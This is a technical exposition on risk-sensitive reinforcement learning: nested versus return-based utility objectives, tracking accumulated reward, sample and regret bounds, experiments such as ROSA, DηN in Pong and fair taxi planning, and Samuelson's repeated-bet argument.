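The transformed-error measure is translation invariant, so each further independent flip adds 1 to the nested value. After 100 flips, the nested value is 100 while the mean is 200, and an agent would prefer a sure 1.1 to the flip at every step. A concave per-step reward can produce the same excessive caution about small independent gambles. Applied directly to the distribution of the two-flip return, the κ = ½ measure gives 2.67, while the nested value is 2, so the algorithm doesn't optimise its own measure of the total either.

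Shen and colleagues used the method to model people in a sequential investment task, where it fitted their choices significantly better than a risk-neutral version. The learned values differ from a utility of return, but that doesn't matter for modeling people's choices.

### Reading a nested value

Any utility of return can be calculated from the full distribution of returns, but a nested value also depends on when the agent learns the outcomes. If the agent learns the results of both coin flips at the start, the nested square root rises from 2.618 to 2.914, even though the payments and their timing are the same and the agent has no decision to make. The agent would accept flips of 0 or 3.7 to learn the results early, giving up 0.3 in mean return. Splitting one step into two can also change the value if it changes when the agent learns something.

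This makes a nested objective hard to explain or check. An auditor can run an agent 10,000 times, record the totals and estimate the expected square root of the total, but the totals don't determine the nested value. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz accept that a measure applied to the whole return is somewhat easier to interpret. For coherent measures, the nested value can also be read as a worst case, which guarantees a minimum mean return under a stated set of model errors. Bäuerle and Glauner add that in certain monotone tasks the nested problem is equivalent to minimising a single coherent measure of total cost, though not a standard one.

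In return, nesting keeps later choices consistent with earlier plans, so an agent that solves the problem again halfway through finds the same plan. Mortensen and Talebi give this as a reason to study recursive objectives, since measures of the whole return can lead to plans the agent later wants to abandon. They also note that controlling the risk of the whole trajectory may still let an agent enter high-risk states along the way, which is unacceptable in some safety-critical applications.

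But an agent can be consistent without nesting. The prospecting robot that searches nearby first and far afterwards would change its plan only if it reset its discount weight to 1 on returning to base. An agent that maximises utility of return also keeps to its original plan if its state includes the accumulated reward and the discount weight. If the objective is the average over the worst share of runs, the agent must also keep the threshold that the designer chose at the start. Picking a new threshold halfway through changes the objective, so the agent may change its plan.

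## How much data and computation does learning take?

Suppose a task has 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, and each step gives a whole-number reward from 0 to 5. An agent with per-step utility can use any standard algorithm by replacing the reward r with u(r). It learns one value for each combination of state, action and number of steps left, for a total of 8,000.

If the designer wants the square root of the return instead, the agent also has to track its accumulated reward, y. With whole-number rewards from 0 to R over T steps, y has up to RT + 1 possible levels by the end, here 101. It has 1 possible level before the first step, up to 6 before the second and up to 96 before the last. These counts add up to 970 over the 20 steps, so the agent has up to 388,000 values to learn.

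| Objective, without discounting | Added to the state | Action values to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step utility | Nothing | 8,000 |
| Nested certainty equivalent | Nothing | 8,000 |
| Exponential utility of return | Nothing | 8,000 |
| Square root of return | y | 388,000 |

A computer can easily store 388,000 numbers, but learning each one from separate experience would be much harder because some totals are rare. If the agent reaches the last step with a total of 90 only once in a million episodes, it would need many millions of episodes to learn what to do there.

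### One transition for every total

Fortunately, the agent doesn't have to learn each value separately, because in most tasks the environment does not react to the accumulated reward. Wu and Xu (2023), in *Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Process and Learning under General Utility Functions*, express this as a property of the transition probabilities. Adding the same amount c to the total before and after a step leaves the probability of the step unchanged:

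P(s′, y′ | s, y, a) = P(s′, y′ + c | s, y + c, a)

One observed transition is therefore informative about every level of y. Suppose an agent takes a gamble on 0 or 7 in the last step and receives 7. Its final utility is √7 = 2.65 if it had nothing before. The agent can also work out that the utility would have been 3 with 2 already collected and 4 with 9. After any earlier step, Q-learning can make the same kind of update for all values of y at once:

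Q(s, y, a) ← Q(s, y, a) + step size × [max Q(s′, y + r, a′) − Q(s, y, a)]

In the task with 100 states, this means at most 96 small calculations per observed step. The environment still has only 400 state-action pairs to explore under either objective, so the larger state increases the computation needed much more than the data needed.

*Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based on Convex Scoring Functions* (2025) covers a wider class of risk measures and relies on a similar separation, because the running total y does not directly affect the next state or cost. An agent that trains a neural network on stored transitions can therefore copy each transition with several different values of y.

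The saving disappears if the environment responds to the total. An opponent in a game may defend more when it is behind, and a gambler cannot stake more than she has. Observations at one total may then be a poor guide to another. Even with reuse, the agent must still explore, trying each action in each state often enough to learn its effects.

A reward given only at the end of a long task also provides little guidance along the way. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) credits Muni and colleagues with addressing this for Bäuerle and Ott's version of the problem by spreading the signal over time. The incremental utility reward spreads the signal for any utility of return.

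### Rounding the total

If rewards can be any real number, the total can take infinitely many levels, and the agent has to round it to a grid. Rounding works only if nearby totals have similar values, which is not true of every policy. Wu and Xu describe a policy that takes a good action when the total is rational and a bad one when it is irrational, so its value jumps between totals however close together they are.

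The value of the best policy has no such jumps if the slope of U never exceeds some limit L. An agent with slightly less reward can always follow the same plan as an agent with slightly more, and it then loses at most L times the difference between their totals.

Rounding errors can build up over the steps. Wu and Xu prove that with T steps and a grid spacing of η, the best value on the grid differs from the true best value by at most T·L·η. With 20 steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and L = 1, keeping this bound to 0.1 requires a spacing of 0.005, or 4,001 levels. With 40 steps, the same bound requires half the spacing over twice the range, or 16,001 levels.

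Bastani, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, round every reward up to a multiple of η. The resulting loss can exceed η, the bound given in their theorem. In a ten-step task with η = 1, a reward of 0.01 at every step is rounded up to a total of 10, while a reward of 1 in nine steps and 0 in the last still totals 9. The agent prefers the small rewards and gets 0.1 instead of 9, a loss of 8.9. In a remark after the theorem, Bastani and colleagues use a safe rule, setting η to the acceptable error divided by the number of steps, T.

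The square root has an infinite slope at zero, so no finite L exists for it if totals can start there. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, need only a weaker condition, uniform continuity: any two totals that are close enough must have similar utilities, wherever they lie. The square root satisfies this because

|√x − √x′| ≤ √|x − x′|

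Keeping the error in utility below 0.1 requires the rounded total to stay within 0.01 of the true one. Over 20 steps, that requires a spacing of 0.0005 and 40,001 levels. Using √(1 + y) instead would reduce this to 2,001 levels, because its slope never exceeds ½, but the agent would be less risk-averse when it has collected little reward.

### Samples from a simulator

Wu and Xu first assume that the agent has a simulator, as Mortensen and Talebi do for nested objectives. Wu and Xu's algorithm calls the simulator n times for each combination of state, action and step, estimates a model from these samples, and runs the recursion with accumulated reward on that model. It uses the same samples for every value of the accumulated reward y.

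For S states and A actions, their theorem implies that the total number of samples needed for an error of ε is at most of the order

S·A·T⁷·L²/ε²

apart from logarithmic factors. Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, reduce T⁷ to T⁴. For 20 steps, this lowers the bound by a factor of about 8,000, and for 100 steps by about a million, if one ignores constants and logarithms.

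A central step in their proof concerns how estimation errors add up. With per-step amounts between 0 and 1, the value of the future can vary by up to about T·L, so its variance at a single step can be of the order T²L². This worst case cannot occur at every step, because the variances at successive steps, averaged over the states the agent visits, add up to the variance of the whole total. That sum is at most T²L², rather than the T³L² that adding the worst case over T steps would give.

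In both bounds, the number of samples depends on the grid spacing only through a logarithm. For example, with 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, a spacing of 0.005 and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, making the grid ten times finer multiplies the number of levels by ten but raises the number of samples in Wu and Xu's bound by about 11%.

For linear utility, Chávez and Li's bound matches the best possible rate for ordinary reinforcement learning. The rate in S, A, T and ε is the same for any utility whose slope stays below a fixed limit. By this measure, making utility depend on accumulated reward adds very little to the amount of data an agent needs.

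The error ε is measured in utility, not reward. With U(G) = log(1 + G), the steepest slope is 1, but the slope at a return of 19 is only 1/20, so an error of 0.1 in utility can lower a certainty equivalent of 19 by about 1.9. The effect is much larger with exponential utility, so an agent that uses it may need much more data even though its state is smaller. With λ = 1 and a certainty equivalent of 10, losing 0.1 in reward changes the utility by less than 0.000005. To keep the loss within 0.1, the bound requires about 440 million times as many samples as it does for a linear utility.

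### Learning without a simulator

Most agents cannot jump to any state they like and must learn while acting. For these agents, researchers measure regret, the difference between the best policy's score and the agent's, added up over all episodes. Wu and Xu prove an upper bound on regret for general utility functions and a lower bound that applies to every algorithm. The two bounds differ by a factor that is a small power of the task's parameters.

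Bastani and colleagues study a different class of objectives. They sort the possible returns from worst to best and take a weighted average:

Φ = ∫ Q(τ) dG(τ)

Here Q(τ) is the return at quantile τ, so Q(0.5) is the median. G is the weighting function in this formula, not the return, and it determines how much each quantile counts. For four equally likely returns of 0, 2, 4 and 10, equal weights give the mean, 4, and putting all the weight on the worst half gives 1. This class of objectives includes the average over the worst share of runs, but not the expected square root of return, because it weights returns by rank without changing their amounts. The mean is the only objective it shares with expected utility of return.

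Bastani and colleagues prove that, for any of these objectives, the agent can still act optimally knowing only the state, the time and its accumulated reward. Their algorithm explores optimistically. It estimates the environment from past episodes and adds an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward at every step. Where the agent has little experience, the algorithm moves some probability from the observed next states to this imaginary one, so rarely tried actions look attractive until the agent has tried them more often.

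With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret over K episodes is at most

4·T^(3/2)·L_G·S·√(5·S·A·K·log(4·S·A·K/δ))

where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and L_G is the steepest slope of the weighting function. Apart from the logarithm, regret grows with √K, so the average loss per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. No algorithm can improve on that rate in general, because the class includes the ordinary mean. For the average over the worst 5% of runs, L_G is 20. The agent then needs about 400 times as many episodes as for the mean to guarantee the same average loss. Wu and Xu note that Wang and colleagues later improved the bound for this kind of objective.

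The formula doesn't contain the number of levels of y, again because transitions are reused. It is a poor guide to how long training will take, because with 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed average loss for the mean falls below 20, the largest loss possible, only after about 230 billion episodes. Bounds of this kind are much more useful for comparing how the difficulty grows than for planning an experiment.

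They also assume that the agent can list all the states. *Provable Risk-Sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* extends the √K rate to agents that use a family of functions to approximate their estimates, for objectives that change by a limited amount when the return distribution changes. Bastani and colleagues further assume that some method can find the best policy once the environment is known. Such methods exist for the average over the worst share of returns, but the theorem doesn't supply one for every weighting function.

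For exponential utility, Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020) show in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning: Near-Optimal Risk-Sample Tradeoff in Regret* that a better proof alone would not remove the heavy data requirements. They give two algorithms that work on the original state and whose regret grows with the square root of the total number of steps. For any algorithm with this rate, regret must also grow exponentially with the strength of risk aversion and the length of an episode, even when they measure the objective on the same scale as the original reward.

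### Several kinds of reward

A taxi company may want its driver to serve two neighbourhoods fairly. In Peng and colleagues' example, a taxi with three time steps left can complete three rides in neighbourhood A, one ride in each, or two rides in B. If the designer values the product of the two totals, the balanced plan is best, because the others score zero. No weighted sum of the totals ranks the balanced plan above both alternatives.

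The agent now has to keep a running total for each neighbourhood, and the number of combinations of totals grows very quickly. The next table shows how many there are for 100 steps, when each reward is between 0 and 1 and the agent rounds totals to whole numbers.

| Kinds of reward | Combinations of totals for each state |
|---|---|
| 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 10,201 |
| 3 | About 1 million |
| 5 | About 10.5 billion |

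Peng and colleagues apply the recursion to rounded totals and prove that the resulting policy comes within any chosen ε of the best expected utility. For d kinds of reward, the computing time is of the order

S²·A·(d·T²/δ)^d

where δ is now how close two sets of totals must be for their utilities to differ by less than ε. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the time by 4 with one kind of reward and by 64 with three. This is practical only for a small d, but it is still far better than considering every possible history, whose number grows exponentially with T.

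The planner can also calculate the values for all states and totals at a given step in parallel. In the reported experiments, a graphics processor was about 560 times faster than an ordinary processor.

The guarantee assumes that the state and action determine the rewards exactly, although the next state may be random. If rewards are random too, the planner needs their distribution, not just their mean. For an unknown environment, Peng and colleagues add an exploration stage in which the agent repeatedly takes the action it has tried least. The number of actions the agent takes is polynomial in the number of states, the length of the task and 1/ε, but still exponential in d. Their theorem also assumes that the algorithm receives the best achievable value as an input, which a designer would rarely know.

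### Policy gradients without accumulated reward

Some algorithms adjust the probabilities of actions directly instead of learning a value for each one. If π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, they calculate how the objective changes with the parameters of π. For utility of return this gradient is

∇E[U(G)] = E[U(G) · Σ ∇log π(a_t | s_t)]

The environment's probabilities don't depend on the policy's parameters, so they drop out of the gradient. This means the agent can run an episode, calculate U(G) once at the end, and use it to weight every action it took. Averaged over episodes, this gives the correct gradient for any U, even if the agent doesn't see its accumulated reward when choosing actions.

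The limitation is in the policies that the agent can reach. Take the earlier choice between a sure 3 and a gamble on 0 or 7, after a first payment of 0 or 9. If the agent gambles with probability p regardless of the first payment, its expected square root is

2.598 − 0.187p

If the policy can't use y, it has a single probability of gambling, p. Raising p changes the objective at a rate of −0.187, so the gradient correctly pushes p to zero, and the agent ends up with 2.598. That rate is the sum of two effects: gambling more after a first payment of 0 changes the objective at −0.205, and gambling more after a 9 changes it at +0.018. A policy that can use y has a separate probability for each first payment, so the agent learns to gamble only after a 9, which is the best policy and gives 2.616.

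In ordinary policy gradients, programmers often weight an action only by the rewards that follow it, because it cannot affect earlier ones. That shortcut can also cause an error here. Taking the square root of the sum of those later rewards makes the agent act as if it had collected nothing so far, so after a 9 it would wrongly favour the sure 3. The correct weight is U(G) − U(y), the sum of the incremental utility rewards from that step onwards. Subtracting U(y) reduces noise and leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the action cannot affect y, the reward already collected.

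A designer can avoid the main limitation by giving the policy y as an input. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, could also learn to add up the rewards it observes. Neither change is necessary if the best policy doesn't depend on accumulated reward, as with exponential utility of an undiscounted return. (The policy may still need to know how many steps are left.)

### When the planning state is a distribution

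Some objectives cannot be expressed as an expected utility. For example, a designer might want the return to be 1 in exactly half of all runs and 0 in the rest. Suppose the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then chooses a reward of 0 or 1. Choosing 1 after heads meets the objective only if the agent would choose 0 after tails, so a planner cannot evaluate the choice after heads without knowing the choice after tails.

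Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz (2025), in *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation*, solve such problems by planning for all branches together. Their planning state is F, the joint distribution of the environment's state x and the accumulated reward y. At each step, the planner chooses a complete rule π(a | x, y), which gives the probability of every action in every situation. The next distribution is then

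F′(x′, y′) = Σ P(x′ | x, a)·π(a | x, y)·F(x, y)

where the sum covers every x, y and a for which y + r(x, a) = y′. This change involves no chance, since F already includes all the random outcomes. If H is the designer's objective for the final distribution, the recursion is

J_N(F) = H(F)

J_n(F) = max over π of J_{n+1}(F′)

This method provably finds the best policy for finitely many states and actions if H satisfies a mild continuity condition. H can be the probability of reaching a target, or the distance between the actual distribution and the one the designer wants.

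The agent that carries out the plan still needs only x, y and the time. Suppose two equally likely routes lead to the same state with a total of 9. If a policy always gambles after one route and never after the other, the agent can replace it with a policy that gambles half the time after both. The joint distribution of state and total stays the same at every later step, so the two policies score equally on any objective of this kind. But the best policy may have to choose at random. In the earlier example, an agent with no coin to look at could reach the designer's target only by choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability.

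Planning is the difficult part. With 100 states and 101 possible totals, F consists of 10,100 probabilities. Even if each probability had to be a multiple of 10%, there would be about 3 × 10³³ possible distributions. A planner that knows the starting distribution can search directly for a good sequence of rules without listing every distribution, but it may miss the best sequence.

For utility of return, H(F) is the sum of F(x, y)·U(y), so each pair (x, y) contributes its probability times its utility, regardless of the other pairs. The planner can therefore choose the best action for each pair separately, and Bäuerle and Rieder's recursion is enough.

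## What have experiments with learning agents shown?

When the state includes accumulated reward, the best policy for a curved utility becomes available to the agent, but a neural network still has to learn it from experience. Bisi, Santambrogio and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-averse policy optimization via risk-neutral policy optimization*, tested whether ordinary learning algorithms can do this. Bisi had earlier worked on reward volatility, but the new method, ROSA, mainly targets risk in the total. It repeats four steps:

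1. The agent runs a batch of episodes with its current policy.
2. ROSA adds the accumulated cost and the discount weight to every recorded state.
3. It sets every cost to zero except the last, which becomes a function f of the episode's total cost.
4. An ordinary learning algorithm updates the policy on the altered episodes.

The paper minimises costs, so a convex f is risk-averse. The experiments used an exponential f, the average cost over the worst share of episodes, and the mean cost plus a multiple of the variance. The last two need an extra number inside f, which ROSA re-estimates after each batch.

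### Trading and walking robots

In the simplest test, the agent chooses a number a between −1 and 1 and receives one random reward whose mean and standard deviation are both 1 − |a|. With a penalty of 1 per unit of variance, for example, the best choice is ½ or −½. Four standard algorithms came very close to the best possible score for the mean-variance and worst-share objectives. But the task has only one step, so it makes no difference whether the designer applies a utility function to each reward or to the total.

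In a second task, the agent has up to ten steps to move a point along a line to a target. Bisi and colleagues used it to measure how much the larger state slows learning. They trained the same four algorithms to maximise the ordinary average return, with and without ROSA's changes, 20 times each. The changes slowed learning slightly but didn't seem to affect the final result. Some of the delay may come from withholding all feedback until the end of the episode. The incremental utility reward, which they did not use, would avoid that.

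The trading test used daily values of the S&P 500 index from the 1980s to 2019, in episodes of 49 days. After 15 million training samples, ROSA's agents had better combinations of mean and variance than agents trained with methods designed for a single risk measure. One of those methods was still far from converging, so ROSA's advantage was at least partly due to faster convergence.

For the hardest test, the researchers trained two simulated walking robots and added noise that grew with the strength of their movements. They ran each setting five times. ROSA's agents improved steadily on most objectives but struggled with the stricter version of the worst-share objective. For one robot, a stronger variance penalty gave a policy with a worse mean and a higher variance than a weaker penalty did, probably because training had not finished. Bisi and colleagues noticed that risk-averse agents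 tended to explore too little and sometimes settled on poor policies. They suggest starting from a policy trained without risk aversion.

These results support the claim that standard algorithms can learn objectives that depend on cumulative return. They are weaker evidence about utility functions, because the only one tested was exponential. Without discounting, as in the trading task, an agent with exponential utility does not need to track its accumulated reward.

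### Choosing from a predicted distribution

In 2025, Ávila Pires and colleagues built DηN (pronounced "din") by modifying a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate the values in Q-learning. The version they modified predicts a set of quantiles of the future return for each action, which together approximate the return's whole distribution. DηN also receives the agent's stock, the rescaled form of accumulated reward, as an input.

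To choose an action, DηN adds the stock to each predicted quantile, applies a utility function f and averages the results. The same predictions can therefore lead to different choices at different levels of stock.

The network learns to predict the reward just received plus the discounted quantiles for the next action. That action is chosen by the same rule, using the updated stock.

Ávila Pires and colleagues tested only functions made of straight-line segments, such as one that penalises each unit of shortfall below a target equally, so they did not test the square root. They judged DηN against the behaviour that each objective required and did not compare it with other agents.

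### Tests on a small grid

The first experiments used grids of 16 cells, with 30 training runs for each. In one, the agent had to produce a specified return by combining rewards of 2 in one corner with rewards of −1 in another. The utility was minus the distance from the target, and the researchers changed the target after training by changing the starting stock. The average error was at most 0.15 for each of eight targets between −8 and 7.

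With discounting, some of these targets may be impossible to hit exactly, so the researchers asked each agent to repeat returns it had already produced. The error stayed below 0.031. In a second grid, with γ = ½, the agent learned to delay a reward until discounting had shrunk it to the requested size. Both grids were deterministic, so these experiments tested control over the total return and did not test risk aversion.

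A third grid did involve risk. One corner gave a certain reward of 1. Another gave 3, but to reach it the agent had to cross a cell that gave a reward of −2 half the time. The objective was the average return over the worst fraction of episodes. As that fraction shrank, the agent went to the safe corner more often, as it should.

In this grid, though, the safe corner has the better worst case only because of discounting. Without discounting, the risky route would return 3 or 1 and so never do worse than the safe corner. With γ = 0.997, the risky route's bad outcome is worth about 0.988 and the safe corner about 0.994. An agent that cares only about the worst outcomes therefore gives up about half its average return to gain 0.006 in the bad case.

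In some episodes the agent earned nothing, which is a poor result at any level of risk aversion. The researchers trace this to errors in the starting stock, which they calculate from the network's predictions. If the agent predicts no shortfall for any action, all actions tie and it picks one at random. Its stock often starts negative and becomes more negative with each step, until the agent can no longer reach the target.

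A fourth grid rewarded risk-seeking. The riskiest route had three cells that each paid 1.5 or nothing with equal chance, so an agent that always followed it would earn nothing in one episode out of eight. DηN reached the top return of about 4.5 in roughly an eighth of episodes but earned nothing in only about 3%. Once one cell had paid nothing, the agent could no longer reach the top return, so all actions had equal value and its random moves often took it to a sure reward. Accumulated reward clearly changed what the agent did. When the researchers set the objective close to risk-neutral, the agent's average return was 2.6, against a best possible 2.99.

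In the last grid, the agent had to collect a set amount of reward in as few steps as possible. Its score fell by 1 for each step and by α for each unit of reward it was short. When the set amount was negative, the agent could accept some losses in exchange for a shorter route.

| Required reward | Best number of steps | Average steps, α = 50 | Average steps, α = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | At most 10 | 10.8 | 13.0 |
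| 1 | At most 8 | 11.6 | 11.8 |
| 0 | 5 | 5.9 | 12.1 |
| −6 | 3 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| −7 | 3 | 3.4 | 6.0 |

Raising α should hardly change the best policy for these requirements, yet it made the agent much slower. Ávila Pires and colleagues suggest that α magnifies small errors in the predicted shortfall, so the agent collects more reward than it needs. A utility function that is very steep on one side may make an agent overcautious in the same way.

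### Asking for a score in Pong

Pong is a video game in which each player tries to hit a ball past the other's paddle. The reward is 1 when the agent wins a point and −1 when it loses one. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained DηN to reach a requested discounted return, again with minus the distance from the target as its utility. They repeated the training 12 times and tested every trained agent with seven different starting stocks:

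| Requested return | Average return | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1.03 | 0.19 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

The agent came close to every requested return except 4, winning or deliberately losing points as necessary. The researchers think it missed 4 because it had too little useful experience of winning by a large margin. The 25-second episodes may also have been too short to win that many points.

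The researchers had cut the episodes from the usual 30 minutes because discounting meant that later actions would hardly have affected the score. The agent acts 15 times a second with γ = 0.997, so a point won after 25 seconds adds only about 0.32 to the return, and a point won after a minute adds about 0.07. They also switched off the random repetition of actions common in tests on these games, so that returns would be deterministic. The Pong result is good evidence that an agent can learn to use stock with images as input, but because returns were deterministic, the agent never had to weigh a gamble built into the game.

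### Covering and representing stock

An agent that has seen only a few levels of stock during training may act badly at other levels. In both the grids and Pong, Ávila Pires and colleagues started each training episode with a random stock. This was enough for the grids, where episodes lasted at most 16 steps. Pong episodes had 375 steps, and the researchers suspect that random starts added little variety in the later steps.

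The researchers therefore changed the stock in recorded sequences of play and recalculated it after each reward, a method they call stock editing. This works because Pong does not respond to the agent's stock. They could not reproduce their Pong results without it. However, stock editing cannot add examples of skills that are rare in the recorded play, such as winning quickly.

The size of the stock causes another problem. Each step divides it by γ, so it grows even when the agent receives no reward. With the settings used for Pong, a starting stock of −4 and no points, it would change as follows:

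| Time played | Stock |
|---|---|
| 25 seconds | −12 |
| 1 minute | −60 |
| 30 minutes | About −7 × 10³⁵ |

Neural networks handle inputs with such a wide range poorly. DηN passes the stock through a single linear layer, and the DηN paper recommends looking for a better representation. Setting γ to 1 would stop the growth, but according to the paper, agents of this type tend to perform poorly without discounting. ROSA avoids the growth by keeping the accumulated total and the discount weight as separate inputs. Both stay within fixed limits, although the discount weight becomes very small late in a long episode.

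### Limits on total cost

In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) moved from small grids to Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. The agent earns reward for completing a task and incurs costs for unsafe behaviour. Designers usually limit the average total cost. An agent that incurs a cost of 0 in half of its episodes and 50 in the other half meets a limit of 25. Moghimi and Ávila Pires instead penalise only the cost above the limit in each episode, which averages 12.5 for this agent. This penalty is convex in total cost, so it is risk-averse. Their agent uses stock to track that total.

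In one driving task, the same kind of agent was trained with each type of limit. With a limit on average cost, the agent's average was slightly below the limit, but single episodes often exceeded it, sometimes reaching more than double. With the risk-averse limit, the average excess was close to zero and the agent earned only a little less reward. This is some of the clearest evidence that using a curved function of the total changes behaviour as intended, because both agents used the same method with different constraints.

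The full method also outperformed all the existing methods it was compared with in 16 navigation tasks, and matched or beat them in six speed-control tasks. Most of those methods differ from it in several ways, so these results are weaker evidence about the utility function itself. Designers can change the cost limit after training, as Ávila Pires and colleagues did with the target in Pong.

### Fair taxi routes

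Peng and colleagues tested planning with accumulated reward on a 15-by-15 grid, where a taxi serves two to five queues of passengers. The taxi has 100 steps and can carry one passenger at a time. One of their objectives is the geometric mean of the queues' totals (for two queues, the square root of their product), so a taxi that ignores any queue scores zero.

This task shows why the geometric mean must be applied to the totals. Each ride serves only one queue, so the geometric mean of a single step's rewards is always zero, and adding it up over the steps would give every route a score of zero.

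The researchers compared their planner with four other methods, using ten random starts for each. One learns a fixed weighted sum of the rewards, two switch between policies that each serve one queue, and one is a form of Q-learning that takes past rewards into account. In a second task, an agent has 20 steps to collect resources while avoiding enemies, and it receives a steep penalty once its damage exceeds 2.

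| Task | Planner with accumulated reward | Best other method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 2 queues | 7.56 | 6.41 | 18% |
| Taxi, 3 queues | 5.00 | 3.46 | 44% |
| Taxi, 4 queues | 2.19 | 1.60 | 37% |
| Taxi, 5 queues | 2.31 | 1.18 | 95% |
| Collecting resources | 3.40 | 1.44 | 135% |

The taxi rows give the geometric mean. Across all tasks and objectives, the planner had the highest score in 19 of 22 comparisons. In the other three, the largest gap was on the total of the worst-served queue, where the planner scored 3.0 with two queues and another method scored 4.1. In a deterministic task, an exact planner could not score below another method on its own objective, so some approximation or fault in the implementation must be responsible.

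The large gaps in the other comparisons show the value of planning for the right objective, but a learning agent would gain less. Peng and colleagues gave their planner a complete model of the environment, while three of the four other methods had to learn by trial and error. Both tasks were deterministic, so the results concern fairness and trade-offs rather than risk.

### A direct comparison of the two objectives

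None of these experiments trains one agent on per-step utility and another on utility of return in the same environment, and such comparisons are hard to find. Zhang and colleagues' robot tests come closest, but the methods that targeted the variance of the return learned so little that the result is weak evidence about the objectives. Dhoot and colleagues test language models on one choice at a time, where the two objectives agree.

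*Portfolio Optimization under Recursive Utility via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a nested objective with ordinary discounted return. Over ten test periods of South Korean fund prices, the agent trained on the nested objective gained 8.2%, while the ordinary agent lost 6.5%. The nested agent's largest fall from a peak was also smaller (10.4% against 12.3%). But an agent trained to maximise return should not earn less than a cautious one if it has learned well and the market behaves as it did in training. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the nested agent did better because of risk aversion, better learning or a favourable market.

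A grid from *Decoupling Time and Risk* makes a direct comparison possible by calculation. The agent chooses one of six cells, and each episode gives a single reward on arrival. More distant cells take longer to reach, and γ is 0.8. The paper works out the best cell for the expected return and for exponential utility of the return. The last row of the table adds the result of applying 1 − e^(−λr) to each reward:

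| Objective | Possible rewards at the best cell | Step on which the reward arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 70 or 0 | 4th |
| Exponential utility of return, λ = 0.5 | 40 or 10 | 6th |
| Exponential utility of return, λ = 1.5 | 20 for certain | 8th |
| Exponential per-step utility, either λ | 40 or 0 | 2nd |

With utility of return, the agent chooses safer cells as its risk aversion increases, but with per-step utility it accepts a 50% chance of no reward at both levels of risk aversion. The two objectives differ here only because of discounting. Every non-zero reward is at least 10, so 1 − e^(−λr) is close to 1 for all of them, and discounting these nearly equal utilities makes the nearest cell the best. Utility of return applies the discount before the utility function, so waiting for a safe reward reduces utility much less.

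A learning experiment could test the more important difference, how agents respond to correlated rewards, with a task in which an early event affects many later rewards. One agent would train on √r and another on √(y + r) − √y, with accumulated reward y as an input. A third could train on the second reward without observing y. Comparing it with the other two would separate the effect of the objective from the effect of observing y.

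## Over what stretch of reward should utility be taken?

An agent that maximises the expected square root of its return is risk-averse about the total of one episode. Most agents run for many episodes, though, and the designer may care about the sum of them all. Over n episodes, the agent maximises

E[√G₁ + √G₂ + … + √G_n]

where G_i is the return of episode i. This is per-step utility again, with whole episodes in place of steps, so it is blind to correlation between episodes just as concave rewards are blind to correlation between steps.

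Suppose an agent runs 100 independent episodes. In each one it chooses between a sure 2 and an even chance of 0 or 5.

| Square root applied to | Best choice | Mean grand total | Standard deviation | Expected square root of grand total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each episode's return | Sure 2 every time | 200 | 0 | 14.1 |
| The grand total | Gamble every time | 250 | 25 | 15.8 |

Within one episode, the sure 2 has a utility of 1.41 and the gamble 1.12, so the first agent never gambles. Yet 100 gambles bring in less than 200 in only about 1.8% of runs. With the square root of the grand total, the sure 2 is better only when all the agent's other reward comes to less than 1.125. (Strictly, the second agent should take the sure 2 in the last episode if it has won nothing in the first 99, which almost never happens.)

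The first agent acts as if each episode's reward were all it would ever have. Its choice would be right if a single coin toss decided all 100 gambles. The total would then be 0 or 500, with an expected square root of 11.2, and the sure 200 would be better.

An agent might want to replace its own utility function. Suppose it values each action at the square root of all the reward the action brings about, and it can bind itself to one rule for all 100 episodes. Committing to gamble is worth 15.8 and committing to take the sure amounts is worth 14.1, so the agent should commit to behaving as if it valued the grand total. This argument works only if the agent counts all the later reward as an effect of the commitment. An agent that maximises the sum of the separate square roots values the commitment to gamble at 112 and the commitment to the sure amounts at 141, so it has no reason to bind itself.

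### Samuelson's repeated bet

The economist Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), recalls offering some colleagues a coin-toss bet to win $200 or lose $100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets. A set of 100 bets has a mean gain of $5,000 and loses money only about once in 2,300 tries.

Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximiser cannot hold both preferences if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the package could lead to. Whatever the results of the first 99 bets, the colleague would still refuse a single bet at his new level of wealth, so adding the 100th lowers his expected utility. He therefore prefers 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

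Exponential utility meets the condition exactly, because an agent with this utility evaluates a gamble the same way whatever it has already won. The agent refuses the single bet at every level of wealth if λ is above about 0.0048 per dollar. With λ = 0.01, the value in Forethought's main example, one bet is as bad as a sure loss of about $36, and 100 bets are as bad as a sure loss of about $3,554. Taking utility over a longer stretch of reward doesn't make the agent more willing to accept independent gambles.

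Samuelson thinks his colleague had a different package in mind, 100 bets that each win $2 or lose $1. This divides one risk into many small ones instead of adding new risks. The same exponential agent values these 100 bets at $48.90, close to their mean of $50. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) explains the mathematical side of the confusion, which is that the law of large numbers concerns averages, while the variance of a sum keeps growing as one adds bets.

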